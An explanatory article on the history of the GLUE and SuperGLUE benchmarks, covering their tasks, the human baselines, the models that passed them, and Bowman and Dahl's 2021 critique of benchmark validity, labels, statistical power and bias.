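# GLUE, SuperGLUE and Bowman and Dahl's critique of language-understanding benchmarks

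## GLUE, 2018 to 2019: what it tested and how models passed the human score

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine English-language tests that gives an AI model a single overall score. Researchers at New York University (NYU), the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind released it in April 2018. SuperGLUE, a harder set in the same style, followed in 2019. Both measure natural language understanding (NLU), a system's ability to interpret text. Models passed the human score on GLUE after about 14 months and on SuperGLUE after about 20. In 2021 Samuel Bowman, the NYU computational linguist who helped create both, and George Dahl of Google argued that this way of evaluating language models was broken.

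A task is a language skill demonstrated in a set format, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. A benchmark is a specific dataset and scoring rule meant to measure performance on one or more tasks, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. Developers train a model on examples paired with correct answers, called labels, and then test it on examples that were not used in training. If the test examples come from the same source as the training examples and were picked in the same way, they form an IID ("independent and identically distributed") test set. A good score on an IID test set shows that the model can handle similar examples, but it is weaker evidence that the model can handle text from other sources.

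Before 2018, researchers usually trained a separate model from scratch for each task, and such models tended to struggle outside their own dataset. By then researchers were also trying pretraining followed by fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model learns from a large amount of general text, for instance by predicting the next word. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled examples of one task. Bowman's *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* describes the hoped-for result as a network "that already understands English when it starts learning a new task". Testing for such a network requires more than one task. Bowman also had a more practical motive. Machine-learning researchers from outside the field kept trying out new methods on language tasks, some of which were no longer open problems, and GLUE gave them a ready-made set of tasks that were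 still unsolved.

### Nine tasks and one score

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled *GLUE* from nine existing datasets, on the grounds that the field already regarded them as hard and interesting.

| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this an acceptable English sentence? | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 |
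| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 391,000 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 | 5,400 |
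| RTE | Does one text entail another? | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Does a sentence entail a version of itself with a noun in place of the pronoun? | 634 | 146 |

Much of GLUE tests entailment, which requires a claim to follow from the given text. In one RTE item, the text is a report that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the model must decide whether it follows that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have one, but the correct answer is no because the text does not entail it.

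WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as a better test of machine intelligence than Turing's. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large: "it" is the trophy. Change "large" to "small" and "it" is the suitcase. Grammar gives no help, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers. GLUE turns this into an entailment question. Given "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry", does it follow that Joan was hungry? (Yes.)

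Developers ran their model on the test examples and uploaded its answers to the GLUE website, which graded them. The organisers held unpublished labels for four of the tasks (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI), and they allowed only two submissions a day so that teams could not tune a model against the hidden answers. Most tasks use accuracy. CoLA uses a correlation coefficient on which uninformed guessing earns zero, and the paraphrase tasks add F1, which balances the true paraphrases a model finds against its false alarms. Where a task has two measures, the website averages them. The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, usually on a scale of 0 to 100, so the 146 test sentences of WNLI count as much as the 391,000 question pairs of QQP.

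The small training sets were deliberate. GLUE put no limits on a model's internal design, so a team could enter nine unrelated models, one for each task. But 634 examples are too few to learn English from, and Wang and colleagues expected the data-poor tasks to favor models that carried over knowledge from elsewhere and to make nine separate models uncompetitive. The results on RTE clearly bore this out. Accuracy was about 56%, close to chance, when GLUE came out, and had reached 86.3% by mid-2019, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

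GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of 1,100 expert-written examples, which shows which features of language a model fails on and does not count towards the main score. The GLUE researchers took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, edited each one slightly to make a pair, and labelled both whether A entails B and whether B entails A. They tagged each example with the phenomena a model must handle to label it correctly, such as double negation or world knowledge. They also checked for annotation artifacts, which are accidental patterns that let a model find the label without the skill being tested. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 32.7% and 36.4%, about what guessing among three labels would give.

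### From 63.7 to 88.4

At launch, the strongest baseline trained on each task separately, with no pretraining beyond single words, scored 63.7. A model using ELMo, an early pretrained language model that represents each word in its context, scored 66.5. OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 in June 2018, and Google's BERT reached 80.2 that October. By early July 2019, XLNet had reached 88.4. These five scores come from the SuperGLUE paper. Other papers give slightly different figures for the early scores. The GLUE paper reports 70.0 for its best launch model, which learned all nine tasks together, and some later work reports 80.5 for BERT.

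The systems that scored 66.5 and 80.2 differed mainly in their pretraining. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* describes how OpenAI trained GPT for a month to predict the next word in 11,038 digital books, which contained nearly a billion words. Google's researchers instead hid random words in the middle of sentences and had BERT fill them in from the context on both sides. Both models use the transformer, a network design that relates all the words of a sentence to one another in parallel instead of reading them in order. Fine-tuning then adapted each pretrained model to each GLUE task. Bowman had assumed that human-level scores were a long way off, and told the magazine that BERT's results on many tasks were "close to what we thought would be the limit".

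On 6 June 2019, Microsoft's MT-DNN scored 87.6 overall, passing the human score of 87.1 (Microsoft, 2019). MT-DNN was based on BERT and learned from several tasks at once. By then the GLUE team was already working on a harder replacement. The human entry continued to fall on the GLUE leaderboard, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reported it in 23rd place.

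### Where the 87.1 came from

GLUE at first had no human baseline, meaning a score from a sample of people to compare models against. Nangia and Bowman (2019) supplied one in *Human vs. Muppet*, mainly to find out how much headroom was left between the best model and the highest score thought achievable. They paid crowdworkers an average of $17 an hour. For each task, workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples, with the answers available on request. They needed at least 65% in practice to continue, but this filtered out very few of them because they could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items per task (145 for WNLI), and the researchers used the majority vote as the human answer. For STS-B, where the answer is a number, they used the mean.

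The human score was 87.1. People outscored BERT on six of the nine tasks, including by 23.5 points on RTE and 30.8 on WNLI. BERT scored higher on MRPC, QNLI and QQP.

Nangia and Bowman call their estimate of human performance conservative, and they seem to be right, since five linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3 on CoLA, compared with the crowdworkers' 66.4. Declerck and colleagues object to comparing people on a sample with systems on the whole test set. One of their examples is the human RTE score, which SuperGLUE reuses and which is based on 500 of 3,000 items. A random sample does not bias the comparison, but 500 items leave a standard error of about one point on RTE, and MT-DNN's overall lead was half a point.

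The oddest result came from the Quora questions, where BERT reached 89.3% accuracy and an F1 of 72.1, against 80.4% and 59.5 for people. BERT probably didn't understand the questions better. The dataset follows a convention about what counts as the same question, and Nangia and Bowman could not find it written down. In the items they print, "How do you prepare for a job interview?" counts as a paraphrase of a question about preparing for one's *first* job interview. Yet a question about which European countries offer Indian citizens mostly free university education does not match one about which countries offer Indian students free education. A model can learn such habits from 364,000 labelled pairs, but a person with 20 pairs and a page of instructions has to guess. If the workers had equalled BERT on this one task, the human average would have been about 88.2, above MT-DNN's 87.6.

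To separate unclear instructions from real difficulty, Nangia and Bowman looked at the items on which all five workers agreed. People scored 93.7 on these and BERT scored 83.5, a gap of 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 on the full data (using their own figure of 80.5 for BERT). This comparison slightly favors people, since the items were chosen by human agreement. But people gained most on CoLA and the two paraphrase tasks, where the labelling rules are hardest to convey, which is consistent with vague guidelines having lowered their scores. BERT still scored higher than people on the unanimous Quora items.

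They also tested BERT with less fine-tuning data. Its score fell from 80.5 to 75.8 with at most 5,000 examples per task, to 70.7 with 1,000, and to 68.5 with 500. On MNLI it fell from about 86% to about 62%. People scored 87.1 overall after seeing 20 examples. BERT and the people had both been exposed to plenty of English beforehand, so most of the difference must come from how many examples each needs to learn the task. A high GLUE score therefore partly reflected how much labelled data came with the benchmark. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization? (2020)* argues more generally that pretraining on any amount of text, fine-tuning, and then testing on identically distributed data favours models that are good at capturing arbitrary statistical patterns in the fine-tuning set.

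### What the average hid

When models passed the human score on GLUE's main measure in mid-2019, the top models scored only 0.42 on its diagnostic set, which contains sentences written to test specific points of grammar, logic and knowledge. Chance on this scale is zero, and six language-processing researchers had averaged 0.80 on a sample of 100 examples.

The launch models had learned that a sentence usually stays true when a word is deleted or a specific word is replaced with a more general one. Some of their failures came from applying this pattern under words like "no", where inference runs the other way, from the general to the specific. For example, "I have no pet squirrels" entails "I have no happy pet squirrels" but not "I have no pets". By 2019, newer models had improved on double negation but still did badly on this kind of inference, sometimes worse than chance.

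The 0.42 should be interpreted with caution. The experts were specialists, whereas the 87.1 came from crowdworkers. The models answered using what they had learned from MNLI, without training on the diagnostic examples. Wang and colleagues also warned in the GLUE paper that the diagnostic set does not reflect the natural distribution of sentences and should not be used to measure general performance. The score is still good evidence that the main tasks seldom require these skills, or that a model can handle those tasks without them.

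In WNLI's test set, 65.1% of the answers are "not entailment", so a program that always gives that answer scores 65.1. For about a year no model did better, including BERT, and many teams submitted the constant answer. BERT's developers left the task out as "problematic". The data was indeed unusual, because sentences from the training set reappeared in the development set, which developers use to check progress, with a different noun and the opposite label. A model that memorised its training data was therefore systematically wrong on the development set, and one of the baseline models released with GLUE scored 9.9% there. But people scored 95.9 on the test set, so the task was solvable.

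Models got past 65.1% with more training data. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, searched Wikipedia for passages in which the same noun appears twice, masked the second occurrence, and offered the other nouns in the passage as wrong answers. This produced 130 million rough imitations of Winograd sentences, of which they kept 2.4 million. They trained BERT on these and then on about 1,300 easier pronoun problems collected by other researchers. They also recast WNLI so that BERT compared candidate nouns for the pronoun's place instead of judging a pair of sentences. Accuracy rose to 74.7%. The two sources of data helped about equally. BERT scored 71.2% with the Wikipedia sentences alone and 71.9% with the pronoun problems alone, against 65.8% with neither. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*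 (2020) lists the next scores as 83.6% and then 89.0% for an ensemble of models. By July 2019 the best score was 90.4%.

Because each task counts for a ninth of the GLUE average, WNLI's small test set decided when models "passed" people. Microsoft credited MT-DNN's record mainly to a new method for WNLI, which raised its score on that task from 65.1 to 89.0. On 146 sentences, that is about 35 more correct answers, which added 2.7 points to the GLUE average. Without them, MT-DNN would have scored near 85, and even seven fewer correct answers would have put it below the human score.

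Those 35 answers probably reflected common sense only in part. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020), a later NYU study, Liu, Huang and colleagues, including Bowman, took SuperGLUE's version of the task and changed only how they put the question to the model. In one format the model judged a single noun, yes or no, while in the other it chose among all the candidate nouns, using the word-prediction machinery from its pretraining. The second format raised accuracy on the development data by 21.1% for RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, and by 10.5% for BERT itself. On the test set, with the five best runs combined, RoBERTa's advantage shrank to 86 against 80. The format therefore explains some of the leap, and better pretraining explains some of the rest.

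The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted this in February 2011. He wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the people assembling the Winograd sentences, that the challenge would draw clever engineers into developing brute-force techniques for one narrow kind of ambiguity, without making progress on understanding. Eleven years later, Davis and his co-authors, including Kocijan, conceded that Hofstadter had been right.

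## SuperGLUE, 2019 to 2021: the harder replacement

SuperGLUE launched in May 2019, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), about a month before MT-DNN passed the human score on GLUE. It kept GLUE's basic design, but its tasks were harder and more varied. GLUE's tasks had used only single sentences and pairs of sentences, and SuperGLUE added questions about whole paragraphs and about what a pronoun refers to. It also kept the limit of two submissions a day and added a limit of six a month.

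### From about thirty proposals to eight tasks

Wang and colleagues kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, RTE and the Winograd sentences. To find the other six, they put out an open call to language researchers and received about 30 proposals. A task needed public training data, a licence that allowed research use, a fairly simple format and answers that a program could grade. It also had to be too hard for the models of the time but manageable for most college-educated English speakers. The team tested BERT and crowdworkers on the candidates that met the other conditions, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do well without long training.

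Bowman and Dahl wrote in 2021 that the team had to turn away most submissions because BERT already matched or beat crowdworkers on them. The SuperGLUE paper gives more weight to other reasons. The team excluded many medical datasets because their owners required credentials, and rejected QuAC, a question-and-answer dialogue dataset, because its unusual format might have tempted developers to build special-purpose models. The paper gives scores for both BERT and people on six rejected tasks. BERT matched or beat people on three and trailed by four to six points on the others. On PAWS, which tests whether two sentences with similar wording have the same meaning, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. The paper lists only some of the rejected tasks, with their creators' permission, so the list doesn't show what share of the 30 failed for each reason. Still, by spring 2019 researchers had few ready-made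 datasets left on which BERT did clearly worse than people.

The table lists the tasks the team kept. BERT++ is the strongest baseline the team released with the benchmark, and DeBERTa is the Microsoft model that led the leaderboard in January 2021. For tasks with two measures, the figure is their average.

| Task | What the model must decide | Test items | BERT++ | People | DeBERTa ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
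| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | 3,245 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Does a text entail a claim it mentions, contradict it, or neither? | 250 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect of a third? | 500 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Which of the listed answers to a question about a paragraph are true? | 1,800 | 47.1 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
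| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap in a statement about a news story? | 10,000 | 71.7 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Does one text entail another? | 3,000 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same meaning in two contexts? | 1,400 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Does the marked pronoun refer to the marked noun? | 146 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | | | **71.5** | **89.8** | **90.3** |

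The SuperGLUE paper prints 300 test items for RTE, almost certainly a misprint for 3,000, since it reuses GLUE's data.

In one MultiRC item, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. One says she can't come because she is sick, but on the day all five turn up. The question is "Did Susan's sick friend recover?", and the model must mark each of five possible answers true or false. Three are true: "Yes", "Yes, she recovered" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party". No single sentence contains the answer, so the model has to connect the friend's illness with the arrival of all five guests and infer that she has probably recovered. A model that marks only the first two answers true earns partial credit on one measure (F1) but none on the other, which requires every answer to be marked correctly. BERT++ met that requirement on 24.1% of questions and people on 51.9%.

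WSC items are shorter. In one, Mark has told Pete many lies about himself, and Pete has put them in his book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful," and the task is to decide whether "he" refers to Pete. The answer is no, because Mark was the liar, even though Pete is the nearer name and wrote the book. The team also kept each sentence from appearing in more than one of the training, development and test sets, which removed the quirk that had made GLUE's version strange.

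The team took the human baseline for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD from published figures and hired crowdworkers at $23.75 an hour for the other tasks. The procedure followed GLUE's human study, but with stricter screening. Only workers who scored at or above the median during practice went on to label 100 random test items per task (all 146 for WSC). The overall human average was 89.8.

BERT scored 69.0, and BERT++, which trained on related datasets before fine-tuning on some of the tasks, scored 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gaps to be "challenging to close", noting that people had perfect scores on COPA and WSC. On WSC, BERT did no better than giving the same answer every time.

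### How fast the gap closed

Most of the gap closed within six months. As *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) recounts, Facebook's RoBERTa scored 84.6 less than three months after the BERT baseline, and Google's T5 scored 88.9 less than three months after that, in October 2019. RoBERTa is essentially BERT with a better training method and more data. T5's score owed a lot to the model's size. Google trained T5 in five sizes, and the SuperGLUE score rose with each increase, from 63.3 with 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 88.9 with 11 billion. A later version of T5 reached 89.3.

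Progress then nearly stopped for over a year. *DeBERTa* (2020), Microsoft's paper on its model, dates the first score above the human baseline to 29 December 2020, when a single 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa scored 89.9. Barnett's *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved the next day. The better-known dates are from the following week. Windows Central's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* reports that Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021 and that DeBERTa took the lead with 90.3 a day later. The 90.3 came from an ensemble, which combines the answers of several trained models.

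By the usual measure, the time models took to pass the human score, SuperGLUE lasted longer than GLUE, about 20 months compared with 14. The common claim that it fell faster is true of the early months. By October 2019 models had closed 95% of the gap between BERT++ and the human score on SuperGLUE (17.4 of 18.3 points). In GLUE's first six months they rose from 66.5 to 80.2, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the human score. SuperGLUE's designers had picked tasks that were hard for BERT, but RoBERTa and T5, which were larger or better-trained models of the same general kind, could do most of them.

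### A lead of one pronoun

The single DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, against 89.8 for people. Averaging the published task scores without rounding the result gives it a lead of 0.0875 points. WSC, the pronoun task, has 146 test items and an eighth of the total weight, so one answer moves the SuperGLUE score by 100 ÷ 146 ÷ 8, or about 0.09 points. One more wrong answer on WSC would therefore have left DeBERTa roughly level with people.

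The human score is much less precise than that. The BoolQ score of 89.0 comes from 100 items, so its standard error is about three points, or 0.4 points of the overall score. Including the sampling error on WiC and RTE raises the overall standard error to about half a point, as large as the ensemble's lead.

The lead also came from one task. People still scored higher than the DeBERTa ensemble on five of the eight tasks, but the ensemble was nine points ahead on MultiRC, which added 1.1 points to its average. Without MultiRC, people lead by 93.1 to 92.3. The ensemble's lead therefore depends largely on whether 66.9 is a fair score for people on MultiRC, and there are reasons to doubt it. Declerck and colleagues report that the score comes from four native speakers whose pay is unpublished. They also found contradictory labels in the data. For a question about what changes an object's motion,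 "Mass of the object" is labelled true and "The object's mass" false. Another item concerns the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt, who died at 81. Nobody could work out its labels by reading carefully, because they mark "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct but "81" and "80" as wrong.

Their wider complaint is that the human scores aren't comparable with one another. As in GLUE, people labelled only a sample of most test sets, including about 3% of BoolQ's. Most of the human scores are majority votes, but the one for WiC averages individual annotators, which tends to give a lower figure. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that the SuperGLUE team handled itself, and some rates are unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay partly explains why models beat people on ReCoRD. That seems plausible, but they did not test whether higher pay would raise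 the human score.

They did run a small test of WiC at a conference in Copenhagen, where they asked 25 participants to judge six items. On three of them, the majority disagreed with the official label. For example, WiC treats "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces" as the same sense of "fall", but only 7 of the 24 people who answered agreed. Six items, some of which the researchers had already singled out as problematic, are not enough to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset, but the results suggest that the human score of 80 on WiC partly reflects disputes about where one meaning ends and another begins. CB has the opposite problem, because its labels follow patterns that a model can easily learn. A claim that appears word for word in the text is usually labelled true, and one that follows "I don't think" is usually labelled false, although a person who doesn't think something is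 so may simply not know.

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, argue that people had not lost to DeBERTa. They replaced the ordinary average with the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise low scores more, and people came out ahead, by 88.7 to 87.6 on the geometric mean. But they averaged ten scores, including two from diagnostic sets that SuperGLUE leaves out of its total. On the eight tasks that count, DeBERTa leads on the geometric mean too, by about 89.9 to 89.1. With all ten scores, people lead even on the ordinary average, so the result depends on including the diagnostic sets and the choice of mean hardly matters.

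These results support only the claim that, by the end of 2020, the best fine-tuned models scored about as well on these eight datasets as the people hired to label them. Microsoft wrote in its announcement that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, since people can solve a new task with few or no examples.

### What the diagnostic sets caught

SuperGLUE kept GLUE's diagnostic set, with the labels reduced to "entailment" and "not entailment". In his 2020 talk *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, Bowman pointed out that T5 was ten points behind people on the diagnostic set while nearly level with them on the main score. In one of his examples, "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends".

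The DeBERTa ensemble passed the human score on SuperGLUE overall, but on the diagnostic set it scored 66.7, only about one point more than T5, while people scored 76.6. Models did improve on the diagnostic set over a longer period, from 38.0 for BERT++ to 72.9 by 2023 for Google's PaLM, which did best on it among the five leading systems.

The second diagnostic set, Winogender, tests for gender bias. Its examples come in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and the model must decide whom the pronoun refers to, which should not depend on the gender. The parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the same answer both times, and people score 99.3. Bowman reported that T5 was ten times more likely than people to act on the irrelevant gender information, which would mean that its answer changed in about 7% of pairs.

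A high parity score means little without high accuracy, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 100. BERT scored 97.8 on parity but got only 51.7% of the answers right, about what guessing would give. Wang and colleagues also warn that although a bad score is clear evidence of bias, a good one does not show that a model is free of it.

In a widely repeated count, Declerck and colleagues found that the best systems beat people on 6 of SuperGLUE's 10 measures (BoolQ, CB, MultiRC, ReCoRD, RTE and Winogender). People still led on WiC, COPA, WSC and the broad diagnostic set. The Winogender win came from a system called Vega v2, which scored a perfect 100.0 on gender parity but −0.4 on the broad diagnostic set, where chance is zero. In the SuperGLUE paper, a crude baseline that averages word representations got exactly the same two scores, with 50% accuracy on Winogender. Vega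 v2 therefore probably gave nearly constant answers on both sets, which didn't lower its overall score because neither set counts towards it. Leaving out Winogender for that reason reduces the count to five wins, all on the main tasks.

### After January 2021

VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* quoted Bowman that month as seeing no reason to think SuperGLUE could detect progress beyond "a small remaining margin". He also said that no successor was coming soon. The benchmark was close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Saturation is different from passing the human baseline, though on SuperGLUE the two nearly coincided. T5 + Meena and the DeBERTa ensemble were 0.1 points apart, about what one WSC answer adds to the overall score.

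Over the next 21 months the top score rose by one point, to the 91.3 that Vega v2, from the research arm of the Chinese retailer JD.com, achieved in October 2022. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place. The developers of leading models now report results on other tests, and CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, describes SuperGLUE as effectively retired since late 2022. By then most attention had moved to chatbots, which can do a task from instructions without fine-tuning. At first they did worse on SuperGLUE than the specialised systems. Declerck and colleagues cite early 2023 results in which ChatGPT, given no examples, scored 85.2 on RTE and 64.6 on WiC.

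Researchers still use the datasets to compare smaller models. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa without fine-tuning, giving it one solved example of each task. DeBERTa averaged 68.4, close to the 68.9 of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters, but over 20 points below DeBERTa's fine-tuned score.

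## Bowman and Dahl's 2021 paper: four conditions for a useful benchmark

A few months after DeBERTa set a record on SuperGLUE, Bowman and Dahl (2021) declared evaluation for many language tasks "broken" in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* Unreliable and biased systems scored so close to the maximum that researchers with a better system had little room to show it. Some other researchers had concluded that IID test sets were no longer useful, and were collecting examples on which current models failed. Bowman and Dahl thought this only hid the problem, which they traced to how people built the test sets. They called for better IID test sets instead.

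Bowman and Dahl set four conditions for a useful benchmark. It should test the task it is meant to test, have reliable labels, have enough statistical power to detect differences between models, and not reward socially biased models. They believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, general language task met all four.

### Validity

A clearly higher score on a valid benchmark is strong evidence that one model is better at the task than another. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple test for validity, but they give minimum requirements. The examples should cover the full range of language that people use in the chosen domain and test every skill the task requires. They should also be free enough of annotation artifacts that a model cannot get near the human score by exploiting them.

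Text that people wrote for their own purposes rarely comes in the form a benchmark needs. Reading comprehension, for example, needs a passage and a question about it, and the questions people type into a real product depend on what they think the product can answer. Some tasks, such as filling in a missing word, need only one text, but success on them often depends more on knowing facts than on understanding language.

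Experts who write examples tend to focus on phenomena the field already studies, which suits a diagnostic set but leaves gaps in a general benchmark. Crowdworkers with short instructions cost less and don't share this tendency, but they write many easy, repetitive items. Bowman had seen this in SNLI, a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs that he built as a student. In an interview with his former adviser, Potts (2023, *Podcast episode*), he recalled that nearly all the pairs were about things like people playing with children or dogs on a beach or in a park. A model could therefore do well by memorising facts about subjects such as frisbees.

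The same interview contains a little evidence for staying with IID tests. For MNLI, the successor to SNLI and later a GLUE task, Bowman's team took text from ten sources and kept five of them out of the training data. They expected models to do worse on the unfamiliar five, but models did about as well on them, so in this case changing the source of the text did not expose what the models lacked. Bowman still doesn't know why the models did so well.

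Bowman and Dahl favor combining experts with crowdworkers. Experts can add examples to a crowdsourced set where they see gaps or artifacts, or they can step in during collection, for instance by paying bonuses for examples that avoid overused words. Bowman and Dahl admit it will be hard to show convincingly that any of these methods produces a valid test.

### Labels

Some wrong labels are careless mistakes, and others come from vague instructions. Several labels per item, pilot studies and better guidelines can largely fix both. Legitimate disagreement is harder to fix. Most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but Bowman and Dahl note that some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. They cite a finding that 20% of the items in several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous.

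Such items let a model beat people without understanding more than they do. Suppose 60% of people would label an item "no" and 40% "yes", so the official label is "no". A person who gives an honest opinion is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote of five people is right about 68% of the time. A model that has learned from the training set how people usually answer can be right every time. If a fifth of the items were like this, they alone would put the five-person vote about six points behind the model in the overall score.

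Benchmark designers can discard ambiguous items, have models predict how annotators' labels divide, or accept any answer that trustworthy annotators support. Keeping ambiguous items is more expensive because each one needs many more labels.

### How many test items are enough

Statistical power is the chance that a test set reveals a real difference between two models. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest lead over the best model of May 2020 that the GLUE test sets could detect with that power: 5.3 points on WNLI, 1.6 on MRPC and 1.0 on SST-2. The improvements claimed in papers averaged 1.7, 0.6 and 0.6 points on those tasks. Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. In one example from the paper, a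 model is truly two points better than another, the two agree on 90% of items, and the test has 500 items. The test detects the lead about one time in four, and when it does, the lead looks almost twice as large as it is.

Bowman and Dahl worry that as models improve, benchmarks will need many more items to detect further gains. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes 5% of a model's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Citing Card and colleagues, they write that a few thousand items are enough to detect the first improvement and that the second needs a hundred times more, though that factor looks too high.

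If each model answered its own random sample of items, the standard formula would give about 24,600 items per model for the first improvement and 300,000 for the second, a factor of 12. But on a benchmark, both models answer the same items, and only the items that exactly one model gets right help to distinguish them. The number of items needed is then roughly 7.85 × *d* / *g*², where *d* is the share of such items and *g* is the gap in accuracy. If *d* stays the same and *g* shrinks tenfold, the number needed grows a hundredfold.

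But *d* is very unlikely to stay the same. Models with 98% and 98.1% accuracy make errors on 2% and 1.9% of the items, so *d* is at most 3.9%, even if they never miss the same item. Models near 80% usually differ much more. Card and colleagues fitted a regression to the answers of ten strong GLUE models, which gives a *d* of about 12.5% for models near 80% and 1.6% for those near 98%.

| Assumption | Items for 80% → 81% | Items for 98% → 98.1% | Factor |
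|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples for each model | 24,600 | 300,000 | 12 |
| Same items, *d* as the GLUE regression predicts | 9,800 | 126,000 | 13 |
| Same items, *d* = 3.9% in both cases | 3,100 | 306,000 | 100 |

The regression is skewed towards high-accuracy models, so 9,800 is the less reliable of its two figures. Even so, the hundredfold claim holds only if two models with 80% accuracy make nearly all the same mistakes. Bowman and Dahl probably underestimated the starting point and overestimated the growth. Their practical conclusion still holds, because every GLUE and SuperGLUE test set except the Quora questions has fewer than 126,000 items.

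Bowman and Dahl also estimate what a very large set would cost. Writing an entailment item takes at least a minute, and each label takes at least 45 seconds. With ten labels each, 500,000 items take 500,000 × (60 + 450) seconds, or about 70,800 hours. At $15 an hour that is $1.06 million, 88% of it for labelling. The total rises to $1.18 million if the team has to discard a tenth of the finished items because annotators disagree. On the same assumptions, a set of 126,000 items would cost about $270,000 before discards. Bowman and Dahl call these writing and labelling speeds very optimistic, but point out that public estimates of the cost of GPT-3 exceeded $10 million. They worry that the field would spend this much only on a few well-funded languages and tasks.

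### Bias

A model can raise its score on ordinary text by picking up the prejudices in it, for example by guessing that a doctor is a man. Bowman and Dahl want benchmarks to favor the less biased of two otherwise equal models, but they doubt that anyone can remove all bias from a test set, or even list the biases that matter. Their example is caste, which affects hiring in India, where the law recognizes it, and sometimes in the United States, but which an American bias researcher could easily overlook.

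Bowman and Dahl propose running a separate expert-written test for each kind of bias alongside the main test. These tests are easier to add or revise as norms change. It is harder to get people to report the results. SuperGLUE made teams run its gender-bias test before they could see their other scores, but a large majority of papers left the result out, including those on T5 and DeBERTa. Bowman and Dahl suggest publication rules, or a leaderboard that shows only a total score that includes the bias results. A combined score would need care, because a model can get a perfect gender-parity score by always giving the same answer.

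*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform to which developers upload the model itself rather than its answers. The platform then measures the model's accuracy, memory use, speed and robustness. If such a platform ran bias tests, developers would no longer decide whether their models were tested for bias.

### The dispute over adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering builds a test set from examples that a chosen reference model gets wrong. This makes the set hard for current models, but Bowman and Dahl argue that it doesn't necessarily make the set useful. If the reference model handles negation well and irony badly, the filter removes most of the items on negation and keeps the ones on irony. A new model with the opposite strengths will then top the leaderboard, though it may be no better overall. Developers could even exploit this by avoiding the reference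 model's pretraining data, so that their own model makes different mistakes.

Bowman and Dahl's main target was Dynabench, a platform from Facebook's AI lab and several universities. People write examples to try to fool a model that responds live, and other people check whether the model was wrong. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance on IID data, because systems in critical settings have to cope with whatever people give them. Fixed test sets also become too easy as models improve, whereas Dynabench can start a new round against a stronger model. In its first four tasks, 33% to 44% of the examples people wrote produced confirmed model errors.

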